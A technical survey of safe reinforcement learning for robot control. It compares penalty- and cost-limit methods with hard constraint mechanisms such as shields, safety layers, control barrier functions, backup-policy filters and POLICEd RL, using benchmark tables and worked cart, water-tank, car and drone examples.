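*CRAX* compares seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. Every method trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds per task and level. A method counts as safe if the average cost of its final policy is below 25. The last column shows how often each method had the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Safe (out of 24) | Highest safe reward (out of 24) |
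|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 6 | 1 |
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 2 |

FOCOPS adjusts a multiplier and also limits how far each update can move the policy. CRPO has no multiplier. It improves the reward when the cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it isn't. The version of P3O in this benchmark is partly self-adjusting, since it raises its penalty weight after violations.

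The count of safe results overstates the differences between the self-adjusting methods. The PID version failed five times, but with average costs of only 25.2 to 26.5. P3O failed seven times, always with an average cost below 30. The fixed weight failed by far larger margins. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, did badly partly because its penalty for an exhausted budget was only 1 per step. Its theory calls for a very large penalty. With a penalty of 20, its average cost on one navigation task fell from 94 to 12, but its reward fell from 35 to −11.

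PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method, but it often earned much less reward than the other methods. On the easiest block-pushing task, it earned 27 with an average cost of 18, while FOCOPS earned 64 with a cost of 24. Unconstrained PPO earned almost the same reward as FOCOPS, but its cost was 228. On the easiest humanoid speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than FOCOPS, with a reward of 2,443 compared to 228. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot has to keep some of its feet off the ground, every method that met the limit earned almost nothing.

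Much of this gap may come from ordinary training settings. The PPO-based methods in the table used a setting that allowed fairly large policy changes in each update. When the researchers tightened it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest block-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, and its cost stayed just below 25. The PID version and P3O improved by similar amounts, and all three overtook FOCOPS. The table is therefore better evidence of which methods meet the cost limit than of how much reward they must give up.

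Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO and 11 other algorithms on nine tasks from a successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds and the same limit of 25. CSPO met the limit on all nine. PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version each met it on five, though several of their misses were small. CPO again exceeded the limit on most of the navigation tasks, by 2 to 8.

CSPO's safety didn't usually reduce its reward. On a task in which the point robot drives to a series of goals, CSPO earned 23.8, PPO-Lagrangian 21.8 and the PID version 6.4. But on a task with a running robot, FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit and CSPO only 2,008. The comparison may also have favoured CSPO, because Belouadah and colleagues chose different values of α for navigation and for walking or running, but kept the other algorithms' settings the same throughout.

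After a violation on the point robot's goal task, CSPO took an average of about 62,000 training steps to get back within the limit, compared with 130,000 for the PID version and 142,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. These figures show how dual lag slows recovery. Even CSPO's recovery time would be too long for a machine that can't survive a single violation.

All of these tasks involve simulated robots. Ramanujam and colleagues built nine industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, blending fuels and managing stock. Many of these combine on-off decisions with continuous ones, and their constraints apply at every step. For example, a power station may have to stay off for a minimum time after shutting down, and there is a limit on how fast it can change its output. Existing algorithms handled some of the problems, but others exposed what Ramanujam and colleagues call fundamental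 limitations.

In the power-station task, the simulator corrects any command that would break the rules on minimum times or rates of change, and assigns the agent a cost when it does so. The simulator therefore enforces these rules, and a low cost means only that the agent's commands rarely need correcting.

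## How do hard constraint mechanisms work, and what must they be given?

The power-station simulator can correct a bad command because its rules apply to the command itself. To keep a machine out of forbidden states, a component must also predict which state a command will lead to before the machine carries it out.

Suppose a cart is 10.5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent chooses an acceleration u, where negative values mean braking. A safety filter allows u only if the cart can still stop afterwards. After 0.1 seconds, the cart's speed is 10 + 0.1u and its distance from the wall is 9.5 − 0.005u, so the condition is

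9.5 − 0.005u ≥ (10 + 0.1u)²/10

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coasting) | 9.500 | 10.000 | Block |
| −2 | 9.510 | 9.604 | Block |
| −3 | 9.515 | 9.409 | Allow |
| −5 (full braking) | 9.525 | 9.025 | Allow |

Solving the inequality gives a limit of u ≤ −2.47. The filter needed the cart's equations of motion and its braking limit, but it didn't need a reward or any experience of crashing. It works on the first run, even if the agent is an untrained network that outputs random numbers.

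Checking one step at a time is enough here. After any action that passes, the cart can still stop, so full braking will pass the next check. The cart therefore always has at least one allowed action, provided it could stop when the filter took over.

### What happens to a blocked action?

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of using such a check. Projection executes the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. Replacement executes some other safe action, such as a fixed emergency response or one chosen at random. Masking limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses. If the cart's agent can choose any acceleration from −5 to 5 and outputs 0, the results are as follows.

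| Method | Acceleration executed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Projection | −2.47 |
| Replacement with full braking | −5 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | Any value from −5 to −2.47 |
| Masking, by rescaling the agent's range to the safe range | −3.73 |

Projection changes the agent's action least, but it puts the cart at the edge of what is safe. At the next step, the cart needs its whole remaining distance to stop, so only full braking is safe. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions. Small numerical errors could then leave the projection without a solution.

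Masking is simple when the list of actions is finite. The software sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest so they sum to 1. For the earlier cart, accelerating is unsafe in state (10, 3), which is 10 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second. If the policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.1, masking changes these to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. In Q-learning, the maximum in the update must also cover only the safe actions of the next state. Otherwise the value of an action the agent can never take could distort the values of earlier states.

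After an action is replaced or projected, the designer has to decide what to record for the agent to learn from. Here the agent proposed 0 (coasting), the cart executed −2.47, and the reward resulted from the executed action. Recording the executed action describes the cart correctly, but many policy-gradient methods assume that the current policy chose every action in their data. Recording the proposed action satisfies that assumption but teaches the agent that coasting is harmless. The designer can also record the proposed action and add a penalty for triggering the filter, so a penalty can be useful even when the filter enforces the constraint.

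### Shields from a finite model

The fast cart's filter relies on a formula for the stopping distance. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the safe actions by elimination, without such a formula. For the earlier cart with one-second steps, it first rules out every state in which all three actions make the cart hit the wall immediately, such as (1, 2). It then rules out states in which every action leads to the wall or to a state it has already ruled out, such as (3, 3). The third round removes (6, 4). When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the viability kernel, and an action is safe if it leads to one of them.

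*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extends this to systems that the engineer only partly knows. The engineer supplies a specification and an abstraction. The specification states the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Software typically translates the specification into a safety automaton, which *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines as a finite machine with a set of safe states. The abstraction is a simplified model that must include every way the real system might respond.

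An algorithm combines the abstraction and the specification into a game in which the environment picks any response that the abstraction permits and the agent picks an action. It then finds the positions from which the agent can obey the specification forever, whatever the environment does. The resulting shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another such position.

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second would add 6 litres and the abstraction treats anything above 99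 as too full.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions, which amounts to masking. If it acts after, it overrides unsafe choices, and this works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed to use a shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system satisfies the specification during and after training if it behaves as the abstraction permits. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when the action could lead some system consistent with the abstraction to violate the specification. The guarantee no longer holds when the real system does something outside the abstraction. For example, if a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The algorithm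 counts such situations as wins for the agent because it does not cover behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

An abstraction includes what can happen but not how likely it is, so a shield would never let the cart on the wet track leave the start, because its brakes could slip every time. Designers who want the cart to move must either accept a small risk or justify a limit on how many times in a row the brakes can slip.

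### Learning only how the constraint responds

A shield needs someone to write the abstraction. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead fit a model to recorded data. Their model predicts only the quantity that has to stay within a limit, such as a temperature or a position, and only one step ahead. If c(s) is its present value, the prediction after action a is

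c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

A small neural network computes g(s), the sensitivity of the quantity to each component of the action. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but is linear in the action. This makes it easy to find the smallest correction that keeps the prediction at or below a limit C:

λ = max(0, [c(s) + g · a − C] / (g · g)), a′ = a − λg

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, must not go past 0.9, and moves by 0.1 in each step for every unit of velocity. The policy proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95, 0.05 past the limit. Here g is 0.1, so λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9. Dalal and colleagues call this calculation a safety layer because it sits on top of the policy network like one more layer. λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the correction problem. The safety layer solves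 for it before each action, whereas the Lagrangian methods adjust their multipliers after measuring the cost of whole runs.

The closed-form correction assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. If the ball heads diagonally into a corner, the formula corrects only for the wall with the larger multiplier. Corners caused no trouble in the paper's experiments. For systems where they might, the paper suggests training a single model on the smaller of the two distances.

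Inertia is a more serious difficulty. For the fast cart, the constrained quantity is the distance from the wall, and an acceleration u changes it by only 0.005u metres within 0.1 seconds. At 10.5 metres, the layer would allow coasting, because the cart would still be 9.5 metres away. Even with a margin of half a metre, the layer would intervene too late. At 1.2 metres, coasting would leave the cart only 0.2 metres from the wall, so the layer would require an acceleration of −60, but the brakes can deliver only −5.

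Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits systems where correcting one or a few steps can prevent a violation, and they leave small margins for inertia. The cart would need a margin as long as its stopping distance. The designer could also constrain the distance minus the stopping distance, but calculating the stopping distance requires knowing the braking limit, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

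Collecting the data can also cause accidents. For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random actions, each of which stopped when it reached a time limit or violated the constraint. Their goal of zero violations therefore applies only to the reinforcement learning that follows. They compare the early stops to industrial practice, in which a cautious backup controller takes over before the machine reaches its true limits. The way the random actions were chosen also mattered more than the accuracy of the predictions. Holding one random action for a whole run gave more accurate predictions than changing it at every step, but a less effective safety layer.

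Zhao and colleagues say the method's key assumption is a linear response to the action. Krasowski and colleagues classify the method as probabilistic rather than provably safe, meaning it may sometimes miss an unsafe action. That classification seems right unless the designer can also bound the fitted model's error.

### Control barrier functions

For machines with known equations, a common choice is the control barrier function, the tool that Xu and Alrifaee turned into a penalty. Its value h falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the controller to satisfy

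dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

at all times, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, h may therefore not fall at all. They prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set, provided the gradient of h doesn't vanish on the boundary.

The theory covers systems whose equations are linear in the action, though not necessarily in the state. The condition is then also linear in the action, so a computer can quickly find the closest action that satisfies it. Ames and colleagues call this filter minimally invasive because it changes the original controller's action only when that action violates the condition.

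For the fast cart, distance from the wall won't do as h, because its rate of change is −v, which the agent can't alter immediately. A better choice is the distance minus the stopping distance:

h = x − v²/10, so dh/dt = −v − 0.2vu

At 10.5 metres and 10 metres per second, h is 0.5. With α(h) = 10h, the condition becomes −10 − 2u ≥ −5, or u ≤ −2.5, which is close to the original filter's −2.47. With α(h) = h, it becomes u ≤ −4.75, so the filter brakes harder while the cart still has spare distance.

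A large α can be unsafe if the software checks the condition too rarely. With α(h) = 20h, the filter allows the cart to coast. This is harmless if the filter runs continuously, because it would make the cart brake a moment later. But if the cart coasts for 0.1 seconds before the next check, h falls to −0.5 and the cart can no longer stop.

A discrete-time version avoids this by applying the condition to the state at the next check. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a linear form in which each step may use at most a fraction s of the current margin. For the cart, this gives the following limits.

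| Fraction s | Margin required after the step (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | −4.74 |

With s = 1, the condition is the same as the original filter's. Smaller values make the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly.

The hard part is finding a valid h. It must leave some available action that satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that the work of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A standard recipe for constraints with inertia, the high-order barrier function, builds the condition automatically from a simple constraint such as x ≥ 0. It can demand more than the machine can do. For the cart, the recipe first limits the speed to α₁x and then requires

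u ≤ α₂(α₁x − v) − α₁v

where the designer chooses the gains α₁ and α₂. With both equal to 1, the cart at 10.5 metres and 10 metres per second is within the speed limit, but the second condition requires u ≤ −9.5. The filter then has no solution, although the cart could stop by braking fully.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect such conflicts in advance for systems with linear equations and linear constraints. Each constraint sets an upper or lower limit on the action, and so does the machine. When they all limit the same input, a safe action exists exactly when the highest lower limit doesn't exceed the lowest upper limit. The paper turns this test into a calculation that covers a whole region of states and finds suitable values for the last gain, if any exist.

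For the cart at 10.5 metres, raising α₂ to 10 relaxes the requirement to u ≤ −5, which the brakes can just deliver. But when the cart is 9 metres from the wall and moving at 9 metres per second, the first term is zero, and the condition requires u ≤ −9 for any α₂. The designer has to lower α₁ instead. For speeds up to 10 metres per second, α₁ = 0.5 is low enough, but a cart moving at 10 metres per second must then stay at least 20 metres from the wall, twice its true stopping distance.

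A machine can satisfy the safety condition and still fail to complete its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a target hidden behind a round pillar. The filter removes the part of its motion that would bring it closer to the pillar, and since the robot isn't moving sideways, it stops. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

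Designers who know only part of the equations can learn the rest. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that adds a Gaussian process to a known approximate model. The method's protection depends on how well the Gaussian process estimates its own errors.

### Simulating a fallback

The first filter in this section can also be described without a barrier function. Before allowing an action, it checks that the cart would stop in time if it braked fully from the next state onwards. Backup-policy filters do the same for more complicated machines. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) lists three requirements: a backup policy, a small base set of states in which a simple controller can certainly keep the machine safe, and a time limit T. A state is acceptable if the backup policy takes the machine from there to the base set within T, without violating a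 constraint on the way.

For the cart, the base set consists of states in which it is stopped clear of the wall, and the backup policy is full braking. From any acceptable state, following the backup policy leads to another acceptable state, so the filter always has at least one action available. Reusing an old plan in predictive control relies on the same reasoning. Here, though, the filter simulates the backup policy only to check the agent's action, and doesn't have to plan the task.

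The designer doesn't have to write down the boundary of the safe set, because the filter tests states as they arise. But a poor backup policy makes that set small. If the cart's fallback brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the cart needs 20 metres instead of 10 to stop from 10 metres per second. If T is one second, even full braking can't stop the cart in time from more than 5 metres per second, so the filter keeps it below that speed. A longer T enlarges the safe set but requires more computation at each step.

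Yun and colleagues therefore train the backup policy itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the base set quickly and safely. Only the base set and its simple controller need a proof; the trained network doesn't. If the network fails from some state, the failure shows up in simulation and the filter rejects that state, so a flaw in the network makes the safe set smaller but not unsafe.

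The guarantee depends on the simulation and assumes that the system's equations are known and contain no randomness. Safety in continuous time also requires a fast enough control rate. The software checks the simulated fallback at a finite number of moments, so the proof needs a limit on how quickly the motion can change between them.

The implementation calculates how a small change in the action would alter the simulated fallback, which yields linear conditions on the action. It then projects the agent's proposed action onto the set of actions that meet those conditions, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Because the projection is differentiable, training can account for the filter's correction when updating the policy network.

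### A policy that cannot cross the buffer

Every mechanism so far corrects the agent's choice or limits its options as the machine runs. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds the constraint into the policy network instead. It places a buffer zone just inside the limit and trains the policy to push the machine back whenever the machine enters that zone. The machine stays within the limit as long as it can't get through the buffer.

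The method cannot test every state in the buffer, so it forces the network to be affine there, meaning that its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. An existing technique, POLICE, does this by adjusting the network's offsets. Testing the corners of the buffer is then enough, because an affine function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner.

Real machines' responses aren't exactly affine, so the engineer needs a bound ε on how far the machine's response in the buffer can differ from some affine model, which can remain unknown. The constrained quantity must fall at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner.

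Suppose the fast cart has a speed limit of 10 metres per second and a buffer from 9 to 10. The engineer has no equations for the cart but can run it, and concludes that its acceleration never differs from an affine model by more than 0.2 metres per second squared. The trained policy must make the cart decelerate at 0.4 or more at both ends of the buffer. The model's deceleration is then at least 0.2 at both ends and, because the model is affine, everywhere between them. The real acceleration differs from the model's by at most 0.2, so the speed never rises inside the buffer.

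The proof fails if ε is too small. An estimate from data can miss the worst case, so Bouvier and colleagues advise overestimating ε. But a high ε may require more than the system can do. With ε = 3, the cart would have to slow by 6, more than its brakes can manage. The method also loses some performance, because the policy starts slowing the cart at 9 metres per second although the limit is 10.

The guarantee applies only once training has produced a policy that passes the test at every corner, so the policy can violate the constraints before then. The finished policy needs no filter or extra calculation when it runs.

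The original method handles only constraints on quantities that the action affects directly, as acceleration affects speed. Acceleration affects distance from the wall only indirectly, by changing speed. A second paper by Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extends the buffer to cover speed as well as position. Inside the buffer, the maximum permitted speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, v ≤ βx, and at each corner of the buffer the policy must brake by at least βv + 2ε.

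With ε = 0 and a top speed of 10, the cart's brakes limit β to at most 0.5, so the buffer has to start 20 metres from the wall, the same distance the high-order barrier function required. If ε is 0.5, β drops to 0.4 and the buffer grows to 25 metres. At 10.5 metres and 10 metres per second, the cart is above the buffer's speed limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though full braking would still stop the cart before the wall. Bouvier and colleagues stress that some violations are physically impossible to prevent, and their guarantee covers only machines that enter the buffer slowly enough.

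### What each mechanism requires

| Mechanism | What the designer must supply | When it protects the machine | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A formal specification and an abstraction that covers every possible response | From the first step | Behaviour outside the abstraction |
| Safety layer | Recorded transitions and a limit on a measurable quantity | After it has learned from the recordings | Inertia, errors in the fitted model, several constraints at once |
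| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid function h | From the first step | Wrong equations, conflicts with the machine's limits, checks that are too far apart |
| Backup-policy filter | Equations of motion, a backup policy and a certified base set | From the first step | Wrong equations |
| POLICEd RL | A machine or simulator to query, and a bound on its departure from an affine response | After successful training | A bound that is too small, or a start outside the region it covers |

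Hard constraint mechanisms differ in how much they must predict. Barrier functions and backup-policy filters need to predict the motion of everything that affects safety. The safety layer needs to predict only how the constrained quantity changes in one step, so it works poorly against violations that take longer to develop. POLICEd RL needs no prediction for individual states, only a bound that holds throughout the buffer, but in exchange it gives up protection during training.

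Other methods start with a policy or a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and extend it as they gather data. According to Zhao and colleagues, these methods need less advance knowledge than filters with a fixed safe set but explore even more cautiously.

### Is the agent still model-free?

The learning algorithm is usually model-free. Krasowski and colleagues survey only model-free algorithms, but they state that every provably safe method relies on a model for its guarantee. The complete system of agent and filter therefore contains a model, even though the agent learns its task only from sampled rewards and transitions.

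This division of labour is useful because the filter's model can leave out most of the task. In the water-tank example, the agent has to save energy, and the heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. The shield needs only the flow rates and the valve's timing. Similarly, a self-driving car's filter would need the car's braking distance but not the passengers' preferences. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that how hard a shield is to build depends on the specification and the abstraction, not on parts of the system that don't affect safety.

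To the agent, a filter is part of the environment. If a cart brakes whenever the agent tries to accelerate near the wall, the braking is part of how the cart moves, and ordinary Q-learning can learn to drive it. With a shield like the water tank's, the agent may need the shield's internal state as an extra input, because whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open, and the agent can't tell that from the water level.

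As with the ISSA safeguard, the agent's own policy can be unsafe without the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training, even if the agent was penalized for each unsafe action it proposed. In POLICEd RL, by contrast, the constraint is part of the policy, so the designer can deploy the policy by itself.

Krasowski and colleagues consider provably safe methods inapplicable when nobody has a trustworthy model of the dangerous part of the system. In their view, the main advantage of penalties and cost limits is that they need no such model. They recommend these methods where unsafe actions do little damage.

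### Large systems and small safe sets

Calculating a safe set exactly becomes impractical for systems with many state variables. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the failure set and can handle safe sets of any shape, but it usually divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables and 100 billion billion for ten. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables. Other methods scale better because they restrict the shapes of the sets they use, but they may leave out many safe states. Yun and colleagues tested their backup-policy method on systems with up to ten variables.

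Engineers often simplify the calculation by using a model with fewer variables and adding a disturbance term to account for what the model leaves out. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model covers everything the real machine can do. Engineers can test this against recorded behaviour, but only for the situations recorded.

If the safe set is too small, the agent's behavior becomes overly cautious. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent might then do nothing except stand at the side of the road. Large penalties can also teach an agent inaction, but the cause and the remedy are different. If the filter rejects every useful action, the remedy is a more accurate model or a better backup policy, not more training.

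### Wrong models and missing options

A filter, like a predictive controller, can fail when the brakes are worn. If the fast cart's brakes can slow it by only 4 metres per second squared but the filter still uses a value of 5, the filter can allow every action in a sequence that ends in a crash.

The usual protection is to assume the worst plausible case. If the engineer expects the brakes to stay above 4 metres per second squared, the filter can use that figure and require 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. With good brakes, the cart then starts slowing down 2.5 metres earlier than necessary. Hard guarantees need such a limit on every disturbance, because no stopping distance is long enough if a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong.

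The filter must also be given the current state. If the cart's distance sensor can be off by up to 0.3 metres, a reading of 10.5 might mean a true distance of 10.2, and the limit on acceleration tightens from −2.47 to −3.98. With a possible error of 0.5 metres, only full braking is certain to be safe. If a machine finds obstacles with a camera and a neural network, it may be impossible to state a reliable limit on the error. Krasowski and colleagues note that a proof for the whole system would also have to cover its perception.

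Sometimes no safe action exists. The machine may start outside the safe set, a disturbance may push it out, or two constraints may conflict. For example, if the cart must not brake harder than 2 metres per second squared because another vehicle is close behind, but must brake at 2.47 or more to avoid the wall, any action violates one of the constraints. The designer has to decide in advance which constraint to relax, and a common choice is to switch to a fixed emergency response.

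Even the best emergency response can fail because of other people and vehicles. For example, another car can hit one that has stopped. Krasowski and colleagues explain that in such cases engineers often weaken the requirement to legal or passive safety, which doesn't count an unavoidable collision as a violation if someone else causes it.

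## How do penalties and hard mechanisms compare on the same task?

An agent trained with a penalty can still violate the constraint, and a filter may block safe actions. A comparison therefore has to measure both task performance and how often the system violates the constraint. In June 2026, Yun and colleagues used both measures to compare PS2-RL, their backup-policy filter, with two fixed penalties, two methods with a cost limit of zero, and two other filters.

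### A car and a drone with unsafe targets

Both simulated tasks reward the agent for following a path that leaves the safe region, so the reward conflicts with the constraint. In the first task, a car weaves from side to side at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds. The target path swings 2.5 metres to each side of the centre line, but the car must stay within 1.8 metres of that line. In the second task, a drone flies a vertical loop while flipping over. The top of the loop is 3.5 metres above the ground, but the drone must stay below 3 metres.

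The penalized agents use soft actor-critic (SAC) and receive a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for every step outside the safe region. CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC use a cost limit instead. Of the other filters, CBF-RL uses a control barrier function, and model predictive shielding (MPS) switches to a recovery policy whenever the agent's action would make recovery impossible. PS2-RL has two versions, one with a hand-designed backup policy and one with a learned backup policy.

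Yun and colleagues trained each method with 10 random seeds and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if every step satisfies the constraint. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Car: safe episodes | Car: sideways error (m) | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
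| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

With the learned backup policy, PS2-RL followed the path more closely than any other method that was always safe. With the small penalty, the car had the same sideways error but left its lane in almost every episode. With the large penalty, it stayed in its lane in every episode, but the error was about twice as large. The drone trained with the large penalty crossed the ceiling in about 10 of 10,000 flights, never by more than 4 millimetres.

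The large fixed penalty was much safer than either of the two methods that used a cost limit of zero. Results for those two methods varied widely between seeds, and on both tasks each method produced at least one policy that violated the constraint in every test episode. One car trained with CPO ended up 77 metres outside its lane.

A filter didn't guarantee good performance. With CBF-RL, the car's sideways error was 1.75 metres, only slightly better than the 1.77 metres it would have had if it ignored the path and drove straight down the middle of the lane. Yun and colleagues attribute this to an overly restrictive barrier function. On the drone, the barrier condition involved only thrust, so the filter couldn't use the drone's ability to rotate. MPS let the car leave its lane in 2.2 per cent of episodes, apparently because it switched rapidly between policies at the lane's edge.

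PS2-RL's results depended heavily on whether its backup policy was hand-designed or learned. The hand-designed policy could bring the car back to safety from 23 per cent of the states in the test region, and the learned one from 33 per cent. For the drone, the share of recoverable states near the ceiling rose from 36 to 69 per cent. With these larger sets of recoverable states, the car's sideways error and the drone's position error fell by about half. With the hand-designed policy, PS2-RL did little better than the large penalty on the car. On the drone, its position error was larger than with the penalty, but its speed and attitude errors were smaller.

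### What the two penalties can show

The car's reward function explains why a penalty of 1 failed. At each step, the agent loses

50 × (sideways error / 1.8)²

plus smaller amounts for errors in speed and heading. Where the path is widest, a car at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres from the path and loses 7.6. If it follows the path out of the lane, it avoids that loss and incurs a penalty of 1. Leaving the lane pays whenever the path is more than about 0.25 metres outside it. The penalty was therefore below the threshold, and an agent that learned perfectly would still have left the lane.

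A penalty of 1,000 is about 130 times the largest saving. An optimal policy under this penalty would follow the path while it is inside the lane and drive along the lane's edge while it is outside. Ignoring the time the car needs to turn, its sideways error would be about 0.36 metres. The trained agents had an error of 1.11 metres, so they were far from optimal. This fits the caution that very large penalties tend to cause.

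A penalty of 10 would also exceed the saving at every step while distorting the critic's targets much less. Yun and colleagues didn't try any values between 1 and 1,000, so their results don't show how much of the gap between 1.11 and 0.53 metres a better penalty would close. They also didn't try a penalty that grows with the size of the violation or one that starts before the edge of the lane.

### Removing the filter after training

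Yun and colleagues also took the best of their ten drone policies and tested it without the filter. For comparison, they added the filter to a policy trained without one.

| Filter during training | Filter during testing | Safe episodes | Position error (m) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0.84 | 2.11 |
| No | Yes | 100% | 0.91 | 1.12 |

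The policy trained with the filter hadn't learned to stay below the ceiling. Without the filter, it crossed the ceiling in every flight, by an average of 0.49 metres at the highest point.

The cart from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. In state (7, 4), only braking is safe, so a filter makes the cart brake whatever the agent proposes. The cart always arrives in (4, 3), so a Q-learning agent that records its own proposals learns the same value, 0.99, for accelerating, coasting and braking. If an engineer then removes the filter, the agent has no reason to prefer braking, and accelerating or coasting leads to a crash.

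Agents trained with the large penalty never had a filter, and they still stayed below the ceiling in 99.9 per cent of flights. If the filter might stop working, for example because a sensor fails, a policy that learned from penalties may be the safer one to use with it.

Training the drone's policy with the filter in place reduced its errors in position, speed and attitude by 41 to 45 per cent compared with adding the filter only after training. Yun and colleagues describe the policy filtered only after training as 41 to 45 per cent worse, but its errors were 69 to 82 per cent larger than those of the policy trained with the filter.

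A likely reason is that the policy trained without a filter always attempts the full loop. When the filter changes its commands near the ceiling, the drone reaches positions and speeds that were rare in training. A policy trained behind the filter has trained on those states. PS2-RL also accounts for the filter's correction when it updates the network.

### How fair is the comparison?

The filter had a large advantage because Yun and colleagues gave it the simulator's exact equations, whereas the penalized agents had to learn from samples. Their results therefore reflect the value of an accurate model as well as that of a filter. A designer with such a model could also use it to improve the penalty, for instance by penalizing the car for entering a state from which it can no longer stay in its lane.

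One way to make the comparison more even is to give no method a model in advance. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes only model-free methods, all with the same underlying learning algorithm and network size. A safety layer in *GUARD* has to learn its predictions from data.

The settings also favoured PS2-RL. The penalized agents used PS2-RL's network sizes and learning rates wherever possible, which keeps the comparison consistent, but these settings may not suit an agent with a penalty of 1,000. For CBF-RL, by contrast, Yun and colleagues tried several settings of the filter and of its reward term.

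Neither task included randomness, sensor errors or differences between the model and the system. With any of these, the filter would need safety margins, and its tracking would probably get worse. The penalized car's tracking might worsen less, because it already follows the path loosely. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work.

The two 100 per cent results on the car also rest on different evidence. PS2-RL has a proof that covers every permitted starting state if its assumptions hold, while the penalized policies have only their test results. A policy with a violation rate of 0.3 per cent would still complete 1,000 independent episodes without a violation about 5 per cent of the time, so 1,000 safe episodes can't rule out that rate with much confidence.

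The results cover only finished policies, so they don't show how many violations occurred during training with each method. The PS2-RL filter can protect the system from the first step of task training, but the backup policy must be trained first, and its training episodes can end in a violation. The drone agents, both filtered and penalized, also started from a policy that had learned the loop without any safety mechanism. Violations in these earlier stages do no harm in a simulator, but on a real drone the stages would need their own protection.

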